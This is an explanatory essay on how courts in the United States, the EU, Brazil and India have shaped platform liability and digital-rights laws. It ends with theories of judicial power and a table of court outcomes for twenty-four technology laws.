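Platform liability concerns when a website is legally responsible for what its users post. Disputes usually begin when one person harms another through a company's platform, and the company has more money than either of them. The United States, the EU and Brazil each adopted a liability rule between 1996 and 2014, and their courts treated the rules very differently.

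### An American law loses half its content

President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act on 8 February 1996. The act made it a crime to send "indecent" material over the internet to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" material where a minor could see it. Section 230 of the act protected websites from lawsuits over their users' posts.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on the day of the signing. Congress had expected a challenge and had required that a panel of three judges hear it, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. The panel blocked the indecency provisions in June 1996. The Supreme Court struck them down in *Reno v. ACLU* on 26 June 1997, less than seventeen months after adoption.

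The Court objected mainly because the law kept adults from material they had a right to see. A website in 1997 had no affordable way to tell a child from an adult, so the only safe way to obey was to withhold that material from everyone. The Court also found the key terms vague, which is dangerous in a criminal law, and thought that parents could use filtering software instead. It refused to treat the internet like broadcasting, where scarce frequencies had justified tighter control. Congress passed a narrower law in 1998, but judges blocked it before it took effect, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's last appeal in January 2009.

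### How one appeals court read Section 230

Section 230 survived because nobody had challenged it in *Reno*. Its House sponsors, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wanted to undo a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. Under traditional defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for everything it prints, while a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only for what it knew or should have known about. The New York judge had treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards, which made it legally safer for a service to remove nothing than to moderate.

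Under Section 230, no online service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The section does not mention distributors.

That silence was the central issue in Kenneth Zeran's case. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and gave Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisements, but he received abusive calls, at one point about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, but new advertisements kept appearing. He sued AOL, arguing that Section 230 removed only publisher liability and that AOL was liable as a distributor because he had told it about the posts.

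The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument on 12 November 1997. It held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the immunity covers both. It also reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, a service would have to investigate every complaint it received, and would find it easier to delete whatever anyone objected to.

The ruling bound courts in only five states, but the Supreme Court declined to review it, other federal appeals courts adopted its reasoning, and within a few years it was effectively the national rule.

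People still dispute whether the Fourth Circuit created that rule or found it in the statute. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that courts had stretched the immunity well past its text, and that Congress would have named distributors if it had wanted to protect them. But a 2002 House committee report cited *Zeran* as a correct reading, and Cox and Wyden defended broad protection in a Supreme Court brief two decades later. The text allowed either reading, so the judges had a real choice. Congress never reversed that choice, though it could have done so at any time with an ordinary statute.

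Congress has significantly narrowed the immunity only once, with a 2018 exception for sex trafficking. In May 2025 it took a different approach to intimate images published without consent, requiring platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. This is roughly the duty Zeran wanted, but it covers only one type of content and is enforced by a federal agency rather than by the victim.

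The Supreme Court came close to ruling on the immunity in 2023. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that Section 230 does not protect a platform's own recommendations, in this case YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. In a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Court held unanimously that hosting and recommending such material did not amount to aiding terrorism on the facts alleged. Since the *Gonzalez* family's claim would fail for much the same reason, the Court sent it back without interpreting Section 230. Twenty-five and a half years after *Zeran*, the Court had still neither endorsed nor rejected the reading of Section 230 that the industry relied on.

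### The states try their own rules

From 2021, state legislatures began to act where Congress had not. Florida and Texas limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. On 1 July 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court set aside the appeals rulings on both laws because neither court had examined everything the laws covered. A majority added guidance that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere merely to make the mix of views more balanced. This made part of the Texas law look very weak, but more than three years after Florida adopted its law, the Court had not decided whether either law was valid.

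The Supreme Court went further in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. On 27 June 2025 it upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law of June 2023 that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority held that adults have no right to see such material without proving their age, so the law burdened them only incidentally and a less strict test of constitutionality applied. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, argued that *Reno* and later precedents called for the strictest test. The majority replied partly that, because technology had changed, an age-check requirement no longer worked as a ban, as it had in 1997.

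In *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis say the decision effectively overturned earlier rulings and that they had warned it would reach beyond pornography. The record since then suggests their warning had some merit.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, brought most of the suits that test this. In August 2025 Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* counted at least a dozen states that had restricted minors' access to social media since 2023, and ten NetChoice suits in which the group had won mostly favourable rulings. NetChoice (2025) reported four permanent injunctions that year, in several areas of law. Biometric Update reported that a federal judge struck down Louisiana's age restrictions. Law360's *NetChoice v. Griffin et al* lists orders against two Arkansas laws, in December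 2025 and April 2026, and Law360's *NetChoice v. Jason S. Miyares* lists one in February 2026 against a Virginia law that limited children to an hour a day.

Those are nearly all rulings by trial judges. Appeals courts have been much kinder to the states:

| State | What the law requires | Before the appeal | Latest ruling above the trial court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | Age checks and parental consent | Blocked | In force during the case; Supreme Court declined to intervene, August 2025 |
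| California | Safer design of services children are likely to use | Blocked | Most of the block lifted, March 2026 |
| Ohio | Parental consent under 16 | Struck down | Reversed, June 2026 |
| Texas | Monitoring and filtering of what minors see | Blocked | Block upheld for the trade groups, July 2026 |
| Tennessee | Parental consent under 18 | Block refused | NetChoice may try again, August 2026 |
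| Florida | Limits on children's accounts | Blocked | Block lifted, October 2026 |
| Georgia | Age checks; parental consent under 16 | Blocked | Block lifted, October 2026 |

The states won five of these seven, wholly or in large part. Counts of wins and losses went out of date quickly. ABA Journal's *Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored by court* reported the Ohio reversal and listed Georgia among the states where NetChoice had beaten a similar law. By mid-October, Georgia could enforce its law because the appeals court had found that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to win, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*.

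The reasons vary, and several have little to do with whether the laws are good ones. In the California case, the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice had not shown, on the evidence so far, that requiring platforms to estimate users' ages was invalid on its face (Bloomberg Law, *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed*). In the Ohio case, a split Sixth Circuit panel also held that NetChoice was the wrong party to assert children's rights (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio’s Social Media Limits for Minors*, 2026). NetChoice asked the court in July to reconsider. The Florida ruling is the most substantive win for a state in the table, because the Eleventh Circuit found the restrictions likely constitutional (MediaPost, *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules*, 2026).

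Mississippi's law binds companies even though Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who helped leave it in force, thinks it is probably unconstitutional. He wrote that NetChoice would likely succeed in the end but had not shown enough harm in the meantime, as Howe reported in *Supreme Court allows restrictions on children’s access to social media* (2025).

In an opinion by Judge Douglas (2026), the Fifth Circuit kept the block on the duty to monitor and filter in Texas's law. *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another In Social Media Law* (Mealey's, 2026) gives the ground as preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law, in this case Section 230. The judges were therefore enforcing a choice Congress made in 1996 over one the Texas legislature made in 2023. The same panel threw out a second injunction because the student group that had won it lacked standing to sue.

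Few of these seven laws are settled, but platforms now generally have to comply in the five states that won while the litigation continues. Challengers of state AI laws have since made the same free-speech arguments.

### Juries reach the design of the product

Plaintiffs have meanwhile found a way around *Zeran* by suing over the product rather than a post. They sue over endless scrolling, autoplay, late-night notifications, and algorithms that introduce children to strangers. They argue that the platform built those features itself, so they are not treating it as the publisher of another person's words.

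In the first such case to reach a jury, a 20-year-old woman said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent. KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta, and found that the companies had acted with malice. Punitive damages brought the total to $6 million. Mealey's *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused a new trial in June and held that Section 230 did not bar the claims. Both companies have appealed.

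Six million dollars is trivial to Meta, but thousands of similar suits are pending. So far the companies have mostly paid to avoid further verdicts. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district settled with every company. Meta then settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only expected defendant.

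New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023, alleging deceptive statements and a public nuisance. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) sets out the result. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. The judge decided the nuisance claim himself. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly to treat young people. He also ordered Meta to change, for five years, how Instagram and Facebook work for children in the state. For example, Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an unconnected adult.

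He rejected the Section 230 defence but acknowledged that he had found no binding authority on it. He relied on recent decisions by other courts, including a 2021 ruling against Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed and a 2024 ruling against TikTok over a video its algorithm had shown to a ten-year-old. The Snapchat ruling concerned the company's design of its own app, which the immunity does not cover. The TikTok ruling treated the algorithm's promotion of the video as the platform's own expression, and the immunity protects only against liability for other people's content.

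The order also briefly addressed AI, requiring Meta to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with minors in New Mexico. The laws the judge was applying did not address such exchanges. He reasoned that Meta could easily have foreseen this misuse, having spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its other rules.

Yet the judge declined to order some of what the state wanted, and this is the most useful part of the judgment for a forecast about courts. The state wanted strict age checks and complained about infinite scroll and autoplay. He agreed that infinite scroll and autoplay cause harm, but wrote of age checks that the solutions "lie in the executive and legislative branches". He reasoned that a federal privacy law limits the data Meta may collect from children under 13, that phone companies and app stores were not parties to the case, and that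 rules for one company would send teenagers to its competitors. He pointed out that Britain, the EU and Australia had all acted through legislation. He largely adopted measures that Meta itself had proposed.

Meta said it would appeal. The five-year period stops running during an appeal if the company posts a bond, and the attorney general told Source NM that the process could take "months, if not years". (A second New Mexico case, over false statements about privacy and hate speech, produced a $25 billion penalty in October. Meta plans to appeal that too.)

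The widest changes came from a settlement of up to $18 billion that Meta reached with states in August 2026, less than two weeks after a federal trial began. Newsday reports that the agreement covers 48 states and includes a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift. The California Attorney General notes that it still needs court approval. Elected state officials and Meta wrote those limits under the threat of a verdict, and no appeals court has ruled on whether the law required them.

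### Europe's vaguer exemption

The EU started with narrower protection. The E-Commerce Directive of 8 June 2000 exempts a company that hosts other people's content from liability as long as it does not know that the content is illegal. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove or block the content. Member states may not impose a general duty to monitor content. An EU host in AOL's position would have been exposed to liability as soon as it learned of an illegal post from Zeran's complaint.

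The directive did not explain how involved a company could be with the content before it stopped being a host, or how much the company had to be told before it "knew". National courts sent these questions to the Court of Justice.

*Google France* (23 March 2010) arose because Google sold advertisers the right to appear when people searched for brands such as Louis Vuitton. The Court held that the exemption covers a service whose role is neutral, meaning technical, automatic and passive. A service loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. Taking payment does not by itself make a service lose the exemption.

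In *L'Oréal v eBay* (12 July 2011), the Court held that a marketplace takes an active role for offers it helps sellers to improve or promote. Even a passive host loses protection if it was aware of facts from which a "diligent economic operator" would have spotted the illegality. In 2021 the Court added that automatic indexing and personalised recommendations do not show that a platform knows about any particular illegal video. The American justices avoided a similar question in *Gonzalez*.

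*Glawischnig-Piesczek* (3 October 2019) tested the ban on general monitoring. An Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove an insulting post and every copy of it. The Court allowed national judges to order a platform to remove identical posts. They can also order it to remove posts with essentially the same message, if it can find them without making its own legal assessment. EU law does not prevent such orders from applying worldwide.

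The EU legislature mostly kept these rules when it passed the Digital Services Act in 2022. The act repeats the hosting exemption and the ban on general monitoring almost word for word. It also codifies much of the case law. Its preamble adopts the test of neutral and active roles and the point about recommendations, and an article provides that a complaint gives the platform knowledge if a diligent operator could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The drafters added a protection similar to one in American law, under which a platform does not lose the exemption merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content. The legislature, not the Court, created the act's large new duties, such as assessing risks and explaining removals.

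That might have settled the matter if not for data protection law. In *Russmedia* (2 December 2025), an unknown person had posted a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services on a Romanian marketplace, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

The quick removal would have given the marketplace a strong defence if only the hosting exemption had applied. But the Court held that the marketplace was jointly responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation for the personal data in the advertisement, and that the hosting exemption is no defence to that law. Before publication, a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another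 legal exception applies. It must also try to prevent such advertisements from being copied.

The facts of *Russmedia* closely resemble those of *Zeran*, including the telephone number, but the results are opposite. How far *Russmedia* reaches is uncertain, because the Court dealt with a marketplace that reserved broad rights to use its advertisements, and a social network might argue that its own case is different. But if the reasoning extends to ordinary posts, platforms would have to check sensitive ones in advance. That is hard to reconcile with an exemption that depends on what the host knows, which the legislature had confirmed only three years earlier.

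### Brazil's court writes a replacement

Brazil's Congress set a clear rule in Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, the internet law of 23 April 2014. A platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. For intimate images published without consent, a platform was also liable if it ignored a notice from the victim. Congress wanted judges to decide what was illegal, rather than companies worried about liability.

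Pressure to change Article 19 grew with election disinformation. The Senate passed a platform bill in 2020, but the lower house pulled it from a planned vote in May 2023 after technology companies lobbied heavily, and the speaker of the lower house abandoned the bill in 2024. Two appeals were already waiting at the Supreme Federal Court, one about a fake Facebook profile and the other about a page mocking a schoolteacher on Orkut, Google's former social network.

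On 26 June 2025 the Court held, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights. It could have stopped there. It went on to set out a liability regime that applies until Congress passes a new law:

- For most crimes and other unlawful acts, and for fake accounts, a platform is liable if it fails to act after a notice. No court order is needed.
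- For defamation and similar offences against honour, the old rule stays. Once a court has found a post unlawful, though, platforms must remove copies on notice.
- For paid advertisements, boosted posts and networks of bots, the Court presumes liability even without a notice. The platform can escape by showing that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.
- For a list of grave content, including terrorism, attacks on democracy, incitement to suicide, and child sexual abuse, platforms have a duty of care. They are liable for a systemic failure to prevent its mass circulation, but not for one isolated post.
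- Email, private messaging and closed meetings keep the court-order rule.

The Court also required platforms to have a complaints procedure, publish annual transparency reports and keep a legal representative in Brazil. It did not make the regime retroactive.

This reads like a statute, and some of the dissenters objected on that ground. They argued that Congress had made a choice in 2014 and only Congress should replace it. The majority replied that a law that fails to protect constitutional rights is itself a violation, and that striking it down without a substitute would have left everyone unsure what rules applied. Both arguments are serious, but the majority's is weaker for the transparency reports and the legal representative, because the gap left by Article 19 did not obviously require either. Congress was also able to act on part of the subject, adopting a law on children's safety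 online in September 2025.

### Removing, interpreting and replacing

| Rule | Adoption | Main ruling | Months between them | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American indecency provisions | 8 February 1996 | *Reno*, 26 June 1997 | 16 | Removed them |
| Section 230 | 8 February 1996 | *Zeran*, 12 November 1997 | 21 | Chose the broad meaning |
| EU hosting exemption | 8 June 2000 | *Google France*, 23 March 2010 | 117 | Defined who qualifies |
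| Brazil's Article 19 | 23 April 2014 | Supreme Federal Court, 26 June 2025 | 134 | Replaced most of it |

*Reno* is the clearest case of a court settling a limit, but it settled only what Congress could not do. For the next 28 years, no general federal duty to shield children from online pornography took effect. Texas passed its own law in 2023, and the Court upheld it because both the technology and the Court had changed.

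Brazil's ruling took the most power from a legislature, because the judges both annulled the old limit on liability and wrote the new one. Its details are also the easiest to revise, because the Court invited Congress to change them. But the Court would probably strike down a law that simply restored Article 19, for the same constitutional reason it annulled the original.

It is harder to decide whether a court or a legislature set the limit when the court was interpreting a statute. The count described earlier credits a court when its ruling makes a law cover or demand less than the text suggests, and in *Zeran* the Fourth Circuit gave an ambiguous immunity its widest scope. Thomas thinks the court removed distributor liability that Congress had left in place, which would mean the court set the limit, while Cox and Wyden think it carried out the statute. The case for crediting the legislature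 is stronger in Europe, where legislators had about twelve years of rulings to consider and voted to keep most of what the courts had held. *Russmedia* is the exception, at least until legislators respond.

On a strict count, courts clearly set the limit in *Reno* and in Brazil, legislators mostly set it in Europe, and Section 230 could be credited to either. Congress passed the law, but the reading that governed American platforms for a generation came from a single appeals court within two years, before most of the companies it protected existed.

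## Why do these disputes reach courts, and who has the last word?

The US Congress never replaced *Zeran*, and Brazil's Congress did not amend Article 19 before judges rewrote it. Political scientists have several explanations for why elected politicians leave such choices to courts. They lead to different predictions about which disputes judges will decide, so we can use the record to test them a little.

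### Politicians who would rather not choose

Graber (1993), in *The Nonmajoritarian Difficulty*, argues that courts often decide issues on which there is no elected majority for them to frustrate, which is the usual worry about judicial review. Party leaders campaign on issues that unite their supporters and prefer someone else to decide issues that divide them. If a court decides, they can blame the judges and keep both factions in the party. In the 1850s, for example, Congress could not agree on slavery in the western territories. It allowed appeals about title to slaves to reach the Supreme Court however little money was at stake. One senator remarked that it had "enacted not a law but a lawsuit", and the question came before the Court in *Dred Scott*.

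On this theory, courts decide the issues that split parties internally, while legislatures decide those that divide one party from another. AI regulation in the United States seems to split parties internally. House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, and the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July.

Graber also thinks that Congress sometimes writes vaguely on purpose. The Sherman Act of 1890 banned monopolisation so generally that judges had to decide which monopolies were illegal. But as a general rule, this fits the data poorly. Sean Farhang's *Legislating for Litigation* examines the significant federal regulatory laws of 1947 to 2008 and finds that Congress wrote about twice as much detail into the parts it left to private lawsuits. The difference was especially large on controversial subjects, where Graber's theory would predict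 the vaguest text. Farhang reasons that legislators leave judges less to decide because they know judges are harder to supervise than agency officials.

Unclear wording still produces cases, whatever the reason for it, as the EU's hosting exemption did for more than a decade.

### Why courts have the power at all

Hirschl (2004), in *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism*, explains why countries let judges strike down laws. He argues that elites who fear losing control of the legislature write their preferences into constitutional rights, expecting sympathetic judges to protect them. Business groups that want less regulation support the change, as do judges who want more influence. Under a rival theory, any party that may soon be in opposition will want strong courts as insurance. Hirschl recounts Tom Ginsburg's comparison of South Korea and Taiwan. In South Korea, three parties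 of similar strength created a fairly strong constitutional court, while in Taiwan one party dominated and the court stayed weak. But Hirschl thinks insurance cannot explain Israel's 1992 reform, which members of both of the largest parties backed.

Neither theory is much help in predicting which cases a court will hear. Hirschl's does imply that established interests should benefit most from constitutional rights, but the technology cases only partly support this. NetChoice has used the First Amendment to protect some of the world's richest companies, while in Europe a student and a small campaign group used the Charter of Fundamental Rights against governments and Facebook.

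A bill of rights gives every later opponent of a law grounds to challenge it, which matters more for a forecast. Ireland lost its case against the Data Retention Directive in February 2009. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights became binding that December, and the challengers who defeated the directive in 2014 relied on it.

### Lawsuits instead of officials

The political scientist Robert Kagan calls the American way of regulating "adversarial legalism" because disputing parties and their lawyers drive the legal process, with less control from officials. *Kagan the Explorer* (Thomas Burke and Jeb Barnes, The Regulatory Review, 2013) explains why this appeals to American politicians. When different parties control different branches and money is tight, a right to sue looks like "government on the cheap", because Congress can offer a remedy without building an agency. Farhang adds that Democratic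 Congresses facing Republican presidents doubted that the president's agencies would enforce their laws, so they let private people enforce them by suing. From the late 1960s to the mid-1990s, private suits under federal statutes rose tenfold relative to population.

Daniel Kelemen applies the argument to Europe in *The Rise of Eurolegalism* (The Regulatory Review, 2011). The EU also divides power among many institutions, and it had only about 25,000 staff when he wrote, so it adopts detailed, enforceable rights and relies partly on private parties to enforce them in national courts. He expects a milder version of the American system because national legal traditions limit the change. If Kagan and Kelemen are right, litigation should be heaviest where a legislature has large ambitions and a small enforcement budget.

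Somebody must still bring the cases, and most people with a grievance never do. Digital Rights Ireland spent more than seven and a half years on the suit that ended the Data Retention Directive. Organisations can sustain a case that long and choose which facts to put before which court. EU data protection law also lets non-profit groups such as noyb complain on behalf of individuals, and complaints to a data protection authority are free. Similarly, American trade associations may sue on behalf of members who could have sued on their own. NetChoice can therefore challenge a state's child-safety rules without any one company having to be a named plaintiff.

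### Courts that build on their own rulings

Stone Sweet (2010) argues in *The European Court of Justice and the judicialization of EU governance* that courts gain authority gradually, through use. For this to happen, people must bring cases, judges must give reasons for their decisions, and the people the law governs must treat those reasons as a guide to what they may do. Later litigants can then base their arguments on earlier rulings. The European data retention cases developed this way from 2014 onwards.

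Whether the court also has the last word depends, in his account, on how hard its rulings are to reverse. Under parliamentary sovereignty, a simple majority in parliament can reverse a ruling. In the EU, reversing a ruling on the treaties can require a treaty amendment that every member state must agree to.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided on 28 June 2024, the US Supreme Court moved a large class of questions to judges by overruling *Chevron*. Since that 1984 decision, courts had applied a statute's text if it was clear, but if it was ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable reading by the federal agency that administered it. Judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, but ambiguity alone no longer gives it that discretion.

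The dispute over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, shows the difference. The legal question is whether broadband is a "telecommunications service" under a statute that Congress last substantially revised in 1996. The Federal Communications Commission changed its answer in 2015, 2017 and 2024 as control passed between the parties. Under *Chevron*, an appeals court accepted the 2015 answer and later, for the most part, the opposite answer from 2017. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit read the statute for itself and threw out the 2024 rules. Unless another court disagrees, a future commission cannot simply change the answer back. An agency that tries to regulate AI under a statute written before modern chatbots existed now faces the same difficulty.

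Supporters of *Loper Bright* hoped it would push Congress to write clearer laws. *The Loper Letdown*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, judges the result disappointing. The group opposed the ruling, but it is hard to find much evidence against its assessment.

### Does winning in court change anything?

Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts rarely produce significant social change alone, because they have no budget or police and depend on others to carry out their orders. His best evidence is school segregation, which the Supreme Court declared unconstitutional in 1954. Ten years later, only about 1 percent of Black children in the South attended school with white children. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act and tied federal money to integration, and by 1972 the figure was about 91 percent.

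This is a serious objection to the idea that courts will decide the limits of AI, but it applies to some rulings more than others. Desegregation needed thousands of hostile officials to act, while a ruling that removes a duty from companies needs almost no cooperation, as Tele2 showed in Sweden. The rulings achieved much less where a government wanted to carry on, as in France. Courts should therefore be better at removing AI rules than at making governments or developers do something new.

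Legislatures can also reverse rulings. *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) used committee reports and a legal database to identify 286 statutes that changed the effect of a Supreme Court interpretation, affecting 275 decisions. Most were routine updates with bipartisan support, and only a minority were rebukes to the Court. Congress was more likely to override a decision when the justices had divided closely, had rejected a federal agency's interpretation or had invited Congress to respond.

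The Court decided several thousand cases in those years, so Congress left the great majority of its readings alone. Congress overrode 86 decisions between 1991 and 1998, but the number fell sharply after that. The two scholars thought a revival likely in the longer run, but said that if Congress failed to reverse *Vance v. Ball State*, a 2013 ruling on workplace harassment, within the decade, that would suggest a lasting decline. Congress did not reverse it in that time. Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026) describes a similar failure in technology law, where members of both parties have tried for nearly a decade to loosen the Court's limits on what can be patented, but every attempt has stalled.

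Christiansen and Eskridge also predicted that agencies would fill the gap left by Congress and that the Court would usually defer to them. *Loper Bright* ended most of that deference. Federal judges' readings of old statutes are now harder to change than at any time in the past forty years.

Constitutional rulings are harder to reverse in theory, but Emenaker finds in *Constitutional Interpretation and Congressional Overrides* that Congress often responds to them with new laws. It later overrode, at least in part, the rulings against 29.3 percent of the federal acts that the Supreme Court struck down under Chief Justice Rehnquist (1986 to 2005). These new laws can still fail. Congress passed one within sixteen months of *Reno*, but judges never let it take effect.

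*An Ever More Powerful Court?* (Martinsen, 2015) challenges the assumption that EU integration simply follows the Court of Justice's rulings. Martinsen studied social policy, including healthcare, and found that politicians have become much more aware of what the rulings imply, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Politicians condition the influence of the Court of Justice*. Olof Larsson, in *Political and constitutional overrides*, looked for reversals where they were most likely, in 27 rulings from 1997 to 2008 that extended EU law against the wishes of governments holding at least 30 percent of the Council's votes. Legislation later overrode seven of these rulings (26 percent) to some degree and wiped out the effect of three. None of the seven responses reduced the Court's powers. Some took a long time; a 2007 ruling that limited Swedish unions' action against a Latvian contractor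 stood for more than ten years before a directive changed part of it.

Larsson's count qualifies Stone Sweet's point about treaty amendments. About two thirds of the Court's cases involve no treaty interpretation, and ordinary legislation sometimes succeeded even against rulings that involved it. But Larsson chose the most contested rulings, so 26 percent is probably well above the rate for rulings in general.

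Judges can also decline to answer. The US Supreme Court rejects nearly all the petitions it receives. When it takes a case, it can decide on a narrower ground, as in *Gonzalez*, or send the case back for more facts, as in *Moody*. Judges have good reason to avoid divisive questions, since their authority rests partly on seeming neutral. This weakens Graber's theory as a forecast, because courts may not settle the questions politicians leave to them.

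### India's right to privacy

These forces combined over a long period in India. In 2012 a retired judge, K. S. Puttaswamy, challenged Aadhaar, a biometric identity scheme that the government had launched without a statute. He could go straight to the Supreme Court because India's constitution lets anyone petition the court to enforce a fundamental right. The government replied that privacy was not a fundamental right, and decisions from 1954 and 1962 supported its position.

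On 24 August 2017 nine judges of India's Supreme Court held unanimously that privacy is part of the constitutional right to life and personal liberty. Any state measure that limits privacy must pass a proportionality test much like the one in the EU's Charter. The Court also urged the government to create a data protection regime. Ministers had appointed an expert committee for that task three weeks earlier.

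Parliament took almost six years after the judgment to pass a data protection law. The government introduced a bill in December 2019, withdrew it in August 2022 and started again. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act became law on 11 August 2023, but it could not operate without rules, which the government issued only in November 2025. Under those rules, most of the duties on companies begin in May 2027, more than nine and a half years after the judgment.

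The act, which followed the central government's 2017 defeat in court, also lets that government exempt any state body it names, on grounds such as security and public order. The same Court would have to decide whether such a broad exemption is proportionate.

In 2018 the Court upheld most of the 2016 Aadhaar statute but stopped private companies from demanding the identity number. Parliament changed the law in 2019 to let banks and telephone companies use the number with the customer's consent. The Court created the right to privacy, but Parliament and ministers have since decided most of what it means for Indians whose data companies or agencies hold.

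### A checklist for AI rules

The theories suggest some features that make a lawsuit over a particular AI rule more likely. Nobody has measured how much weight each deserves.

- The costs fall on a few companies that can pay for years of litigation, or that belong to an association which will sue for them.
- The rule affects speech, privacy, property or another right that a constitution or charter protects.
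- A central term is unclear, especially one that legislators could not agree on.
- Private people can sue to enforce the rule, or the responsible authority is too small to do it alone.
- Another level of government claims power over the same subject.
- An agency has based the rule on an old or ambiguous statute.
- Opponents can sue before the duties begin, and earlier rulings already give them an argument.

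A state law requiring AI developers to publish warnings about their own products would have at least four of these features, while a public grant for AI safety research would have almost none. The list indicates only how likely a rule is to be challenged in court, and a rule with every feature may still survive the challenge.

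## How often do courts change technology laws?

US government researchers keep a list of the federal laws that the Supreme Court has struck down, but not of those it has upheld. The Claremont Review of Books notes this gap in its review of *Repugnant Laws*, a 2019 book by the political scientist Keith Whittington, who counted both. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Often Has the U.S. Supreme Court Upheld a Federal Law?*, Whittington explains that Congress was "more interested in when the Court has gotten in its way".

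In technology law, too, people remember the Data Retention Directive and *Reno* because judges intervened. Few remember *Laserdisken* (2006), in which the Court of Justice upheld a copyright rule that stopped a Danish retailer from selling films imported from outside Europe. Laws that nobody challenges leave no case to remember. Anyone who judges the power of courts by the well-known cases will therefore overestimate it. A useful base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred, requires choosing those cases (the reference class) without regard to what the courts did.

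### Twenty-four laws

The table covers major laws adopted between 1995 and 2022 whose main purpose is to regulate digital data, online content or online services. The European half contains only acts that the European Parliament and the Council passed together, and the American half only federal statutes. The table excludes laws on telecoms networks and cybersecurity, and it stops at 2022 because courts have had little time to examine later laws.

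Each law gets one code, based on the greatest change a final ruling has made to a main provision. "Narrowed" means a court cut back an important right, duty or exception, beyond ordinary clarification. "Untested" means courts have made no major ruling on whether the law is valid. Two parts of the Communications Decency Act have separate rows because courts treated them so differently.

| Law | Adopted | Outcome | Main ruling |
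|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Protection Directive | 1995 | Upheld | *Lindqvist*, 2003 |
| EU Database Directive | 1996 | Narrowed | *British Horseracing Board*, 2004 |
| EU E-Commerce Directive | 2000 | Narrowed | *Russmedia*, 2025 |
| EU Copyright Directive of 2001 | 2001 | Upheld | *Laserdisken*, 2006 |
| EU ePrivacy Directive | 2002 | Narrowed | *Tele2/Watson*, 2016 |
| EU Data Retention Directive | 2006 | Annulled | *Digital Rights Ireland*, 2014 |
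| EU General Data Protection Regulation | 2016 | Untested | None |
| EU Geo-blocking Regulation | 2018 | Untested | None |
| EU Copyright Directive of 2019 | 2019 | Upheld | *Poland v Parliament*, 2022 |
| EU Platform-to-Business Regulation | 2019 | Untested | None |
| EU Digital Markets Act | 2022 | Upheld so far | *Bytedance*, 2024; appeal pending |
| EU Digital Services Act | 2022 | Upheld so far | *Amazon*, 2025; appeal pending |
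| US indecency provisions | 1996 | Annulled | *Reno*, 1997 |
| US Section 230 | 1996 | Untested | None |
| US Digital Millennium Copyright Act | 1998 | Upheld | *Universal v. Corley*, 2001 |
| US Child Online Protection Act | 1998 | Annulled | Permanent injunction, final in 2009 |
| US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | 1998 | Untested | None |
| US Internet Tax Freedom Act | 1998 | Untested | None |
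| US Anticybersquatting Act | 1999 | Upheld | *Harrods*, 2002 |
| US E-Sign Act | 2000 | Untested | None |
| US Children's Internet Protection Act | 2000 | Upheld | *American Library Association*, 2003 |
| US CAN-SPAM Act | 2003 | Upheld | *Kilbride*, 2009 |
| US Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act | 2006 | Upheld | *Interactive Media*, 2009 |
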